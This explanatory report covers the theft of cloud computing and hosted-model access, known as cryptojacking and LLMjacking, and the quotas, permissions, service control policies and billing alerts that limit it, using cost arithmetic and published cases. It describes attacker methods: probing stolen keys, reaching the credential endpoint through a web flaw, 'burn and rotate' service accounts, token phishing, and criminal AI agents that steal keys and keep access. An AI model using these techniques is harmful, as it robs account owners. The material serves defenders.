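# Protecting machine-learning cloud accounts from compute theft: quotas, spending caps, least-privilege access, service control policies and billing alerts

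## Cloud accounts, metered computing and how it is stolen

A cloud provider rents out computers and software over the internet and bills each customer for metered use. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Companies that build or run machine-learning systems buy two expensive services from them. They rent machines fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that do machine learning's heavy arithmetic, and they pay to use ready-made AI models that run on the provider's own hardware. Anyone who gets hold of a customer's password or key can order the same services, and the customer is charged for them. Thieves who run the machines to earn cryptocurrency are cryptomining, which some writers call cryptojacking. Using someone else's paid access to AI models without permission is called LLMjacking,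 after the large language models (LLMs) that most such thieves want.

These thieves rarely need to break the provider's defences. AWS said in *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* that a mining campaign which began in November 2025 exploited no flaw in any AWS service and needed only valid credentials. AWS therefore places such thefts on the customer's side of what it calls the shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the platform and the customer secures its own use of it. So the controls that matter here mostly limit what someone can do or spend with a valid credential.

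### Accounts, principals and credentials

In this report, a "cloud account" is the unit that holds a customer's resources and receives the charges. AWS calls it an account, Google Cloud a project and Azure a subscription. A large company may have hundreds, which it manages together as an organisation, arranged as a tree. At AWS, the top of the tree is the root, the branches are organisational units, which can contain further units, and the cloud accounts are at the ends. Each account can have only one parent unit. According to Cloudwards, the top is called the root management group at Azure and the root node at Google Cloud. One AWS account, the management account, creates the organisation, pays its bills and attaches rules to the branches.

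A principal is the person, program or role that the cloud recognises as making a request. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. A credential, such as a password, access key or API key, proves the principal's identity. Programs use access keys to sign their requests. An API key is a single string that a program sends with a request to an API, the interface through which programs send instructions to a service.

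AWS passwords and access keys last until someone cancels them. Temporary credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* (IAM is the AWS system for identities and permissions). AWS generates them on request and rejects them once they expire. A program on a rented machine can get new ones whenever it needs them, so nobody has to paste a permanent key into its code.

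The difference matters because leaked keys can stay exposed for a long time. ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* reports that Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked secrets, verified 64,024 different AWS key pairs that had surfaced in public between August 2022 and August 2026. Of the keys the company tested, 88% still worked, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. A temporary credential leaked in the same way would have been useless by the next day. AWS incident responders still find that exposed long-term credentials are the most common way attackers get in.

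Hosted model services, which run AI models for customers and charge by use, have added new kinds of credentials. AWS's service, Amazon Bedrock, accepts long-term and short-term API keys, and Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* notes that they give access only to Bedrock. That limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, but Bedrock is what an LLMjacker wants. Developers had treated certain Google Cloud API keys as only billing identifiers, but those keys later gave access to Gemini, Google's family of models. Google told The Hacker News (2026) that it had since begun to detect and block leaked keys when someone tries to use them to access Gemini.

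### What the thief takes, and what it costs

A rented machine costs money for every hour it runs, busy or idle. Suppose that a machine with eight GPUs rents for $40 an hour, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic and not any provider's list price. In the mining campaign that AWS described, the thief set up groups of machines, each group aiming for 20 machines at once and able to grow to 999. One group of 20 would cost:

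20 machines × $40 = $800 an hour, or $19,200 a day.

At 999 machines, the cost would be $39,960 an hour, but the provider's limit on how many machines an account may run would normally stop the growth far short of that.

Hosted models have a different meter. The provider counts tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and usually sets one price for input and a higher one for output. The security company Sysdig did the sum in May 2024, in the first published account of LLMjacking. Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, then cost $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens. Bedrock let a customer process 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, a region being a group of data centres in one part of the world. Sysdig took the average of the two prices, $0.016, and assumed a thief working flat out in four regions:

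500 × $0.016 = $8 a minute in each region

$8 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day.

The average assumes that the thief's customers send as much text as they get back. Under the same limits, the cost would be $23,040 a day for input alone and $69,120 for output alone. The price and the model are out of date, but the same method works for any current model. The price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the provider will process in a minute gives the burn rate, the money a thief can spend per minute with the access obtained, which is $32 in Sysdig's example.

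Charges for a hosted model end when the requests end, so cancelling the stolen credential can be enough to stop them. But machines that a thief has already started keep running and costing money until someone shuts them down.

### A theft in five steps

Compute theft begins with leaked credentials. Truffle Security found keys in the history of public code repositories, in datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face, in packaged software and in the logs of automated builds. In a 2024 case that Sysdig described, thieves took credentials from a server running an outdated web framework. Temporary credentials leak too. In a September 2025 case that AWS reconstructed, a thief exploited a flaw that let outsiders send requests through a web application. The thief used it to query an internal address that supplies a rented machine with temporary credentials, and then used those credentials for an hour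 and a half.

Next the thief tests the credential, preferably without running up charges that someone might notice. The miners in the AWS campaign checked how many machines the account could run, then sent launch requests marked as dry runs, which check permission without starting anything. The thieves Sysdig described asked a model for an answer of minus one tokens, which was bound to fail. An error about the number meant that the credential could reach a working model, while "access denied" meant that it could not. Their script could check credentials against ten AI services. Both kinds of probe leave unusual entries in the activity log before any serious spending starts, which gives a defender a chance to respond.

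The thief then looks for what else is within reach. In the September 2025 case, the thief tried to create a new user, was refused, and turned to Bedrock. The web server's role had permission to use Bedrock, although the customer later confirmed that there was no business reason for it. The thief also moved to another region, probably because companies often watch unused regions less closely. A thief who lacks access at first may still gain it. In a case from May 2026, described by the security company CrowdStrike and reported in Business Standard (2026), the thief started without access to AI models, obtained temporary credentials with wider permissions, and completed the provider's sign-up requirements in the victim's name. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* warns that some thieves ask the provider for a higher quota. Companies that have never used hosted models are also at risk. *Cybercriminals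 hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found several victims that had never switched the service on.

Once thieves have access, they can start using or reselling it within minutes. The miners in the AWS campaign had their software running within 10 minutes of first getting in. The thief CrowdStrike described sent nearly 200,000 requests in an initial two-minute burst. Reselling model access requires a relay, a program that accepts customers' requests and forwards them under stolen credentials. Customers never see the credentials, and the seller can switch from one to another. Google calls such relays "LLM Mixers". *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has also begun to see criminals divide the work, with some breaking in and others selling the access. One relay offered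 unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Sellers can set prices this low because they pay nothing for the tokens.

The owner learns of the theft only once it is under way, perhaps from an alert or an unexpected bill. Sometimes the company's own software starts to fail because the thief is using up the quota it needs. Cancelling the leaked key may not stop the theft. The miners in the AWS campaign had created a new user with its own access key, and had switched on a setting that blocks deletion of their machines until someone turns it off.

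### Why LLMjacking is harder to see

AWS lists several signs of cryptocurrency mining on machines and networks: connections to mining pools (servers that share out work among many miners), GPUs that stay busy for no business reason, traffic to unfamiliar addresses, and unauthorized programs. A security team can look for all of them with tools it probably already has.

An LLMjacker needs no new machine. The thief's computer, or a relay, sends the request straight to the provider, which runs the model on hardware the victim never sees. The victim has no mining program to find and no odd traffic on their network. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* (2026) cites researchers at FortiGuard Labs, who say that conventional monitoring misses the activity because the traffic looks benign. The remaining evidence is the provider's activity log, token count and charges. The text of the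 thief's prompts is recorded only if the owner had turned on a separate log for it, and Sysdig saw thieves check that setting before they went ahead.

Google also says that mining drains an account gradually, while LLMjacking causes a spike within hours. Mining can still start quickly, as the ten-minute start in the AWS campaign shows. The two differ more clearly in cost. AWS puts the usual cost of mining at hundreds to thousands of dollars, while Mandiant has seen model charges pass $100,000 in a day.

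The two crimes can overlap. Sysdig later analysed a break-in where the intruder used Bedrock models and also launched GPU machines to train models. Training does not require contacting a mining pool, so a defender who watches only for mining traffic could miss it too.

### One request, from permission to bill

Suppose a thief has copied an access key and uses it to request a model run on Bedrock. AWS first authenticates the principal, a step that would reject an expired temporary credential. This key is valid, so the request goes on to the controls.

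1. The permission check. AWS refuses whatever no policy explicitly allows, and a single explicit "deny" in any policy that applies overrides every "allow", as AWS (2025) sets out. If the key belongs to a principal with no permission to use Bedrock, the theft ends here at no cost.
2. The organisation-wide rule. A service control policy (SCP) sets the most that principals in member accounts can be permitted to do, and grants nothing by itself. The request needs an "allow" at every level from the root down to the cloud account. AWS in fact consults these rules before the principal's own policy, but a request has to pass both, so the order does not change the answer. SCPs do not apply to the management account.
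3. The quota. This is the provider's limit on how much of a resource the cloud account can use at once or per minute. A request over the limit fails. A quota on tokens per minute therefore caps the burn rate, but a patient thief can spend at that rate all month.
4. The activity log. At AWS this is CloudTrail, which records who made the request, from which address and in which region. It records refusals as well: the failed attempt to create a user in September 2025 is the earliest trace of that thief.
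5. The billing record. Some time after the model has answered, the provider turns the use into a line of cost data.
6. The alert or the cap. A billing-anomaly alert sends a message when cost or usage departs from the expected pattern, and somebody still has to read it and act. A spending cap makes the provider stop further chargeable use at a set sum.

Permissions, organisation-wide rules and quotas can block a request before it costs anything. Alerts and caps based on billing data act only after some money has been spent, and the loss by then is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. At Sysdig's figure of $32 a minute, each hour of delay costs $1,920.

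### Four views on where to put the weight

Most specialists would use all of these controls, but they disagree about which matter most. Some argue that credentials will always leak and alerts will always lag, so the owner should set a hard ceiling on use, in machines, tokens or money. Others argue that most stolen credentials could do far more than their owners needed, so the best protection is to limit what each one can do. Those who favour detection and response think machine-learning work is too changeable for tight limits, and would rather spot misuse quickly and cut it off. A fourth view is that the main responsibility lies with the cloud provider, which sees the abnormal charges first. A victim quoted in TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* argued that the provider should halt or verify such charges automatically.

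## Recorded thefts: how fast, how costly and for what purpose

All four views rest on the same few published cases. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports the largest sums. Google's threat researchers wrote it with Mandiant, which had responded to several such thefts during the year. In some cases thieves ran up more than $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Sysdig's researchers coined the term "LLMjacking" in 2024, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*.

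### How fast the money goes

One of the thefts has figures exact enough to give a rate. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, describes a thief who supplied stolen API keys to a reseller and made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours. The victim's token bill came to nearly $1 million. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 28,800 seconds, so:

500,000 calls ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 17 calls a second

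$1,000,000 ÷ 480 minutes ≈ $2,000 a minute

$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 a call.

These are averages from rounded figures, and the peak may have been much higher. The average of $2 per call is surprisingly high. At $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, the rate in Sysdig's 2024 example, $2 would buy 125,000 tokens, or about as much text as a novel. The calls were probably very long, or went to models that cost far more per token, or both. Limiting only the number of calls would therefore have been a poor way to limit the money at risk.

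At $2,000 a minute, each hour of delay costs about $120,000. A group of 20 mining machines, at an assumed $40 an hour each, costs $800 an hour, so this theft cost 150 times as much per hour. Some press accounts claim more than the evidence supports. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes costs reaching "six digits in six minutes". Even in the $1 million case, costs would have taken about 50 minutes to reach $100,000 at the average rate, and Google itself describes the timescale as hours.

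Slow thefts can cost nearly as much. In *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, Duggan (2026) describes how a thief used a stolen key to run up about $600,000 in charges over three weeks at a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

| Theft | Charges | Time | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief supplying a reseller (Markovic) | nearly $1 million | under 8 hours | about $2,000 a minute |
| One-day cases (Google) | over $100,000 | 1 day | about $70 a minute or more |
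| AI-evaluation non-profit (Duggan) | about $600,000 | 3 weeks | about $20 a minute |

The non-profit lost $600,000 at $20 a minute, a hundredth of the rate in the $1 million case. Quotas of the size in Sysdig's example would not have limited this theft, because they would have allowed $32 a minute. An alert that took two days to arrive would have saved the non-profit most of the $600,000, but would have come far too late in the $1 million case.

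### Getting round the limits

Some of the thieves in Google's cases tried to increase how much they could take. A group Google tracks as UNC6993 got in through a misconfigured key for a service account, the identity that Google Cloud gives to a program. The group then tried to generate more API keys and enable more services in victims' projects, according to Google's report, as quoted by TechRadar. Charges quickly passed $100,000.

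UNC6993 also tricked people into handing over access tokens. It ran a fake portal for joining a group of LLM users. The page sent visitors to the real model service's website and asked them to paste back a block of data containing an active access token. A service issues this kind of token after a user logs in, so anyone who holds it can skip both the password and the second login step.

Another thief signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements, chose premium models and sent them large volumes of requests. To get past the rate limits, the thief repeatedly created a service account, used it briefly and deleted it, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". Sugue adds that the thief watched the provider's billing pages to measure the cost to the victim. Rotating service accounts gets around a limit on each identity, but should fail against a limit on the whole cloud account. It also requires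 permission to create identities, which a program that only calls a model doesn't need.

Duggan mentions a case from October 2026 in which attackers linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing and ran a model at the victims' expense. A quota on the victims' own projects would probably not have limited this use, because the model ran in the attackers' projects.

### Who buys stolen access

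A thief can use half a million calls in a working day by reselling access to customers. Jet Night, the reseller in the $1 million case, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. A comparable lawful subscription costs between $100 and $250, so Google concludes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone would be weak evidence, but Jet Night has also announced several outages on its Telegram channel, which Markovic reports were probably caused by victims discovering the thefts and revoking their keys.

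The victim's loss bears little relation to what the reseller earns, because a reseller who pays nothing for tokens has no reason to limit their use. One victim owed roughly $1 million for less than eight hours of use. A reseller charging $60 for a monthly subscription would have to sell more than 16,000 of them to bring in that much.

In another of Google's cases, an attacker registered a web address that resembled that of one of the victim's internal machines, and used it to pass the company's AI access to a resale operation called newapi.pro. The operation's paying customers used up the victim's quotas. Because of the disguise, an analyst skimming network records for signs of resale could have mistaken the traffic for the company's own.

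According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a grey market has grown up to meet demand for the most advanced models, which have become expensive and are not offered everywhere. Its short-lived sellers, known to buyers as "transfer stations", supply the models at a fraction of the retail price. Unit 42 adds that many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can use, because they do not want to interrupt customers whose work is unpredictable. These providers add up the use and bill for it later.

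Some thieves keep part of the access for themselves. One set up public relays to several companies' models and rebranded them all as D1337-KAIROS. The thief also installed a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system) that sent its instructions to a language model and ran the resulting commands on the machine.

### Stolen keys that pay for more theft

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Every step uses tokens that must be paid for, and attackers who use agents against companies can charge those tokens to other people's accounts with stolen keys.

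The clearest evidence concerns ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. By August, criminals were using it on companies that had not consented, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition still circulate. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its operator connects it to an outside one, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

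From 3 October to 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent requests to MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoy machines for observing attackers. Amazon reported on 13 November that the requests included the agents' operating memory, their running notes on their campaigns. The main finding was that criminals used ARTEX to steal keys to AI models, then used those keys to power their own agents (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Pirater pour survivre* ["Hacking to survive"]). This means one victim's account can be billed for the search that finds the next victim's key.

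The agents looked for keys where companies store many of them together. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, they targeted LiteLLM, a gateway that passes a company's requests to various model providers, and Dify, a tool for building AI applications. Both tools need working keys to run, and some companies leave the tools open to the internet.

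Amazon's decoys show that the cycle of theft exists, but they cannot show how much of this activity runs on stolen keys. The FBI found that most ARTEX operators used Chinese models, especially the cheap DeepSeek Flash family. That suggests that operators care about cost, which makes free tokens attractive, but also that many can afford to pay for the models they use.

In September 2026 Google described a thief who broke into one organisation's cloud systems and built a set of agents there from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours without needing a human operator to fix problems or change network addresses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Criminals have also used AntiFox, an offshoot of ARTEX, to look for credentials and break into AWS accounts, according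 to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists common signs of an attack by agents, including the use of newly discovered credentials, very fast decisions and quick changes to requests that fail.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues in remarks that Sugue quotes that a company that locks down its models protects itself from runaway costs and others from the cheap automated attacks that attackers would have run with its tokens. If so, even a company that expects its provider to refund stolen usage has a reason to prevent the theft.

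### Seconds from theft to first use

Decoys also show how quickly thieves try stolen credentials. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting files that appeared to hold AWS credentials on decoy servers. Each credential would send an alert if used. On 29 August 2026 a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on Bedrock with the cheapest text-generating model. The same operator returned from other addresses and took 53 credentials in six days. The operator's script requested the usual AWS credential files and others named after OpenAI, Anthropic and several AI coding tools. It disguised its requests as coming from AI companies' web crawlers, mixed with ordinary browsers, and used 43 to 473 false names per run.

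Amazon described a similar result on 3 December, from a test using a decoy that appeared to offer AI agents a choice of tools, one of which handed out cloud credentials. An agent picked that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions and had tested the credentials within ten seconds, according to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). It then carried out 94 actions, one every eight seconds on average, including listing the account's users and storage and scheduling jobs that would maintain its access.

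Real accounts have been taken over almost as fast. On 28 November 2025 an intruder went from first access to full administrator rights in eight minutes (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Sysdig). The intruder had found working credentials in publicly accessible storage. This was the break-in, mentioned earlier, in which the thief used both Bedrock models and GPU machines. The intruder compromised 19 principals, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, so cancelling the first stolen key would have left 18 other compromised principals to find.

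A defender who misses a thief's first test of a stolen key may still have time to prevent most of the loss. Nobody can read an email and respond within ten seconds, but a thief who tests the key on the cheapest model has spent almost nothing by then. In the costliest case on record, the charges took hours to build up.

### The attack on Perplexity

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has published an unusually detailed account of a failed attack. The attacker wanted credentials for Bedrock's models, according to *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026). In late October 2026 the attacker opened a handful of disposable user accounts and quietly began to explore. On 2 November an AI agent took over with rapid sweeps. The largest sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of about 62 a second, and Markovic reports a peak of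 more than 200 a second. Two smaller bursts, of about 9,300 and 12,700 requests, followed the next day.

In many of the requests, the agent tried to make Perplexity's servers contact the internal address that supplies cloud machines with temporary credentials, the same method that worked in the September 2025 case at AWS. It tried to disguise the destination by using web addresses that redirected to other addresses, and domain names that can point to a harmless machine when a server checks them and to an internal one moments later. Perplexity says two controls stopped every attempt: a check on which addresses its servers were about to contact, and a check on whether each user had permission for what the request asked.

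The agent also guessed at the names of secret files in Perplexity's cloud storage. AWS's activity log recorded 3,681 failed attempts over 14 hours, and the agent opened no private file. The attacker used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 network addresses to avoid being blocked, and gave up within a week of the first large sweep. Quotas, caps and billing alerts played no part because the agent never obtained a credential it could use to spend money. Perplexity's own agent platform detected the probing in the application's logs and reported it to the security team.

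During the attack, the team traced the attacker's server and found more than 10,000 publicly readable files on it. The files showed that the attacker was running Cairn, another open-source tool for penetration testing with AI agents. Its agents record what they learn as facts and hand each other new tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks in 19.5 hours. The agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends but later returned to 19 of them and tried something new, so a defender cannot assume that a blocked attempt is over.

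The files also contained evidence of break-ins at two other companies, which Perplexity warned but did not name. At one, the agent found a customer's access token that someone had deleted from the current code but not from the version history. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take control of that customer's workspace. The evidence for these break-ins is weaker than for the attack on Perplexity because it comes largely from the attacker's files, and an AI agent can record a success it did not have. Perplexity could check the agent's notes against its own logs only for the attack on its own systems.

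### Mining on stolen machines

Cryptocurrency mining is the older and less costly form of compute theft. In a recent campaign, which began on 2 November 2025 and which AWS detected that month, thieves used stolen credentials to reach two services at once. According to AWS, these were Amazon EC2, which rents out machines, and Amazon ECS, which runs containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs). A defender who checked only the list of rented machines could have missed mining software running in containers.

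Most of the thieves' preparations look innocent on their own, because engineers also use dry runs to test their permissions, create extra users and protect important machines from accidental deletion. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, identified the campaign by linking several signals that together indicated a likely attack.

Intruders do not always exploit the most valuable access they gain. In July 2026 the security company Darktrace described an intruder who took over "LiteLLM-Proxy", a gateway machine with permission to use Bedrock. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that the intruder used it to mine cryptocurrency. Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over mining. If Google is right, the next intruder on such a machine may use its Bedrock access instead, which could do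 the owner more harm.

### The thefts nobody publishes

Google does not say how many thefts it investigated, how many victims there were or how much they lost in total. Duggan points out that its figures therefore describe "the large cases Google chose to show" rather than averages. The figures are also the amounts charged, and a victim may pay less if the provider grants a refund.

Decoys avoid part of this problem, because nobody chooses which attackers will arrive. But they measure attempts, not how many would have succeeded against a company with ordinary defences. According to Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, attempted attacks on AI systems recorded by Amazon's decoys rose by about 800 per cent in six months, to about nine times the earlier number. Owners also build decoys to be easy to rob, so the speeds recorded on them are probably close to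 the fastest possible.

Many of the investigators have a commercial interest in the threats they report. Sysdig, Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Duggan's company sells a feed of threat data. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, describe "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents within a few weeks, on a company blog that invites readers to book a product demonstration. They work for Wiz, which Google owns. Google also owns Mandiant, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among separate companies would be. Google and AWS may well be right when they trace thefts to customers' leaked credentials, but that explanation also suits them because it puts the responsibility on the customer. These interests don't make the individual cases false, but they do affect which ones the public hears about.

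Published cases also overrepresent thefts in which controls were missing or failed, because when a quota or an early alert stops a thief after $200, the owner changes the key and nobody writes a report. This probably makes alerts look less effective than they are. Perplexity's account is a rare exception, and the company had a reason to publish it because it shows its defences working.

The most useful figure for a company would be the yearly chance of a large theft, but no provider publishes a loss rate for all its accounts. Suppose that strict limits would cost a company $5,000 a year in delayed work and would prevent a $1 million theft. If the yearly chance of that theft is one in 100, the expected loss is $10,000 and the limits are worth having, but at one in 10,000 the expected loss is only $100 and, on average, they are not. The published cases are consistent with either probability.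 A small company might reasonably choose the limits anyway, because a single $1 million bill could put it out of business.

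## Limiting how much an account can use: quotas on chips and tokens

A company that cannot estimate its yearly chance of a large theft can still limit how much a theft could cost. This is the best argument for the first view, that a ceiling on use should be the main protection. Most other controls depend on somebody telling a thief from an engineer. Whoever writes a permission policy has to guess which requests will be legitimate, and whoever reads an alert has to judge whether a busy night is a theft or a training run. A quota needs no such judgement, because the provider refuses any request that would take the cloud account over its limit, whoever sent it. So a quota still limits the loss when a key has leaked, its permissions were too broad and nobody is awake to read the alert.

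In the $1 million case, quotas that allowed $30 a minute would have limited the cost over eight hours to $14,400. A low quota may also shorten a theft, because the company's own software runs out of quota sooner and somebody investigates.

Quotas are weaker against slow thefts, such as the three-week one at the non-profit. Keeping that loss under $50,000 would have required quotas that capped usage at about $1.65 a minute, which might have been too little for the non-profit's own work.

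### How providers count chips

AWS sets quotas on rented machines in virtual processors, the shares of an ordinary processor that come with each machine, even when the customer is paying for the GPUs. According to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, each account has a separate quota in each region for each group of machine families. The P family contains the large GPU machines used for training. Stopped machines do not count towards the quota, but reserved capacity does, even when it is idle.

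Suppose an account has a quota of 384 virtual processors for the P family. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* gives the size of one current P machine as 192 virtual processors, and that machine has eight GPUs. So:

384 ÷ 192 = 2 machines, or 16 GPUs, in one region

16 GPUs × 6 regions = 96 GPUs, if the account has the same quota in six regions.

At the assumed $40 an hour each, the 12 machines would cost $480 an hour, or $11,520 a day. The owner may think of the limit as "two machines" and never add up the limits across regions.

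An AWS quota limits the number of GPUs only loosely, because customers can also switch between machine types in the same family without asking for a new quota. An older P machine has eight GPUs but only 96 virtual processors, so a quota of 384 processors would allow four of them, with 32 GPUs in total. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* sets out separate quotas for spot machines, which are spare capacity that AWS sells cheaply and can take back at short notice. A thief can therefore use the spot quota and the regular quota at the same time.

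Google Cloud counts the GPUs themselves, by model and region, in each project. It also limits the project's total number of GPUs across all regions. A project might have a quota of 16 GPUs in each of six regions, but if its global limit is also 16, a thief can run only 16 GPUs at once instead of 96. Spot machines use the ordinary quota until someone requests a separate Spot quota for the project. The project then has two quotas in each region, so a team that never uses Spot machines has a reason not to request one.

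Google counts TPUs by the chip, with a separate quota for each TPU version in each region and another for Spot use. Its documentation describes a global limit for GPUs but none for TPUs. An owner with TPU quotas in several regions should therefore add them up to work out how much a thief could run.

Azure, like AWS, counts virtual processors by region. Each subscription has two limits per region, one for the machine family and one for all families combined, and a new machine has to fit under both. The regional total stops a thief from filling every family's quota at once, but Azure has no equivalent of Google's global GPU limit.

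### How much a token quota allows a thief to spend

For hosted models, the owner can turn quotas into money with one formula:

greatest burn rate = the sum, over every model and region, of tokens allowed per minute × price per token

A quota of two million tokens a minute, at $15 per million tokens, allows charges of up to $30 a minute, or $43,200 a day. Sysdig's 2024 estimate of $46,080 a day used the same formula for one model in four regions. Four months later, Sysdig raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day because thieves had begun to use Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model.

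Both the limits and the prices have changed since then. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026) gives a default of five million tokens a minute, ten times the limit in Sysdig's example. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts the model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Sysdig averaged its two prices, but doing that here would give the wrong answer, because AWS now counts input and output differently. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, each output token from this model uses up five tokens of quota. A thief can therefore buy either of these in a minute:

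5 million input tokens × $3 per million = $15

1 million output tokens × $15 per million = $15

An output token costs five times as much as an input token and uses five times as much quota, so the mix of the two doesn't affect the most a thief can spend. That maximum is $15 a minute in each region, or $86,400 a day across four regions, which is nearly twice Sysdig's first estimate. On some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, an output token uses ten tokens of quota but still costs only five times as much as an input token, so a thief can run up the largest bill by sending very long inputs.

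Some defaults are much higher. In AWS's main US region, the default for Claude Opus 4.7 is 30 million tokens a minute. At $5 per million input tokens, that allows $150 of use a minute, or $216,000 a day, from one model in one region, which is more than enough for the $100,000-a-day thefts that Google reported. An account may have the full allowance even if its owner never calls Opus 4.7, although AWS gives some new accounts less. For a newer model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives an input price of $8 per million tokens, so a quota of a million input tokens a minute would allow $11,520 a day.

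The formula leaves out one kind of charge. A program that sends the same long text repeatedly can have the provider store it in a cache, and pay a lower price each time the model reads it again. AWS does not count these cached reads towards the quota, but the customer still pays for them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they cost $0.30 per million tokens. Suppose a thief sends 1,000 requests a minute, the request limit that AWS gives for this model, and each one rereads 150,000 cached tokens:

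1,000 × 150,000 × $0.30 per million = $45 a minute.

That is three times the burn rate that the formula gives, and it is added to that rate. Resold access could plausibly produce this pattern, because coding agents reread their earlier work at every step. Here the limit on requests sets the ceiling. But AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* says that some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, have no limit on requests per minute. For those models, the formula gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed maximum.

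Bedrock also has a daily token quota for each model. By default it equals the per-minute quota multiplied by the 1,440 minutes in a day, so it adds no protection. If AWS agreed to lower it to a tenth of the default, the company could still work at full speed for 2.4 hours a day, but a thief using Sonnet 4.5 in one region could spend at most $2,160 a day on uncached tokens instead of $21,600. This would disrupt work that comes in bursts less than cutting the per-minute quota would.

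### Services without a fixed limit

The formula requires a number of tokens per minute, and for Google's Gemini models there may not be one. Google serves customers on its standard pay-as-you-go plan from a shared pool of capacity. Each organisation's requests get priority up to a threshold, but Google Cloud says that traffic "isn't strictly capped" there, because the service also handles requests above the threshold when it has room. A customer who receives the error code for exhausted resources has therefore run into heavy demand from other customers, not a fixed quota. Google Cloud's *Dynamic shared quota* already described this arrangement in July 2025 and said that customers had no predefined limits.

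The threshold also rises with spending. For the larger Gemini models, an organisation that has spent between $10 and $250 in the past 30 days gets priority for 500,000 tokens a minute, rising to 10 million once it has spent more than $50,000. Google totals spending across the organisation and moves it to a higher tier automatically, and nothing in its description excludes a thief's spending. A thief who ran up more than $50,000 could therefore gain 20 times as much priority capacity for the rest of the theft.

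This is a serious gap in the first view, because thieves already steal Gemini keys. A Gemini account's owner has to set a spending cap or prevent most credentials from reaching the models at all. A company could also send its requests through its own gateway and limit them there, but a thief with a Google credential can bypass the gateway and call Google directly.

Azure still assigns each subscription a quota of tokens per minute for each region, model and type of deployment. The customer divides this quota among its deployments, the copies of a model that its programs call, and can give a deployment less than the full amount. This limits how much a thief can use with only that deployment's key, but it doesn't stop one who can create or edit deployments from using more.

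### How ceilings rise

Quotas tend to rise over time. A research team asks for a quota of 384 virtual processors for a two-week training run, finishes the run and moves on. Nobody asks the provider to lower the quota, because an unused quota costs nothing and the team may need it again. A thief who gets into the account can use whatever part of the quota the team is not using, which after the run is all of it. Providers also raise quotas without being asked. AWS increases its limits on rented machines as a customer uses more of them, and Google says a project's quotas may grow in the same way.

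Account owners can review their quotas regularly and lower them when they need less. AWS advises customers to request enough for their current and planned use, plus 10 to 30 per cent, and an owner could use the same rule to set a lower quota after each large project. But AWS's quota system is built to handle requests for increases, and a customer who wants a lower limit usually has to ask the support team. It may be easier to run each large training job in its own cloud account and close the account afterwards, which also removes the raised quota.

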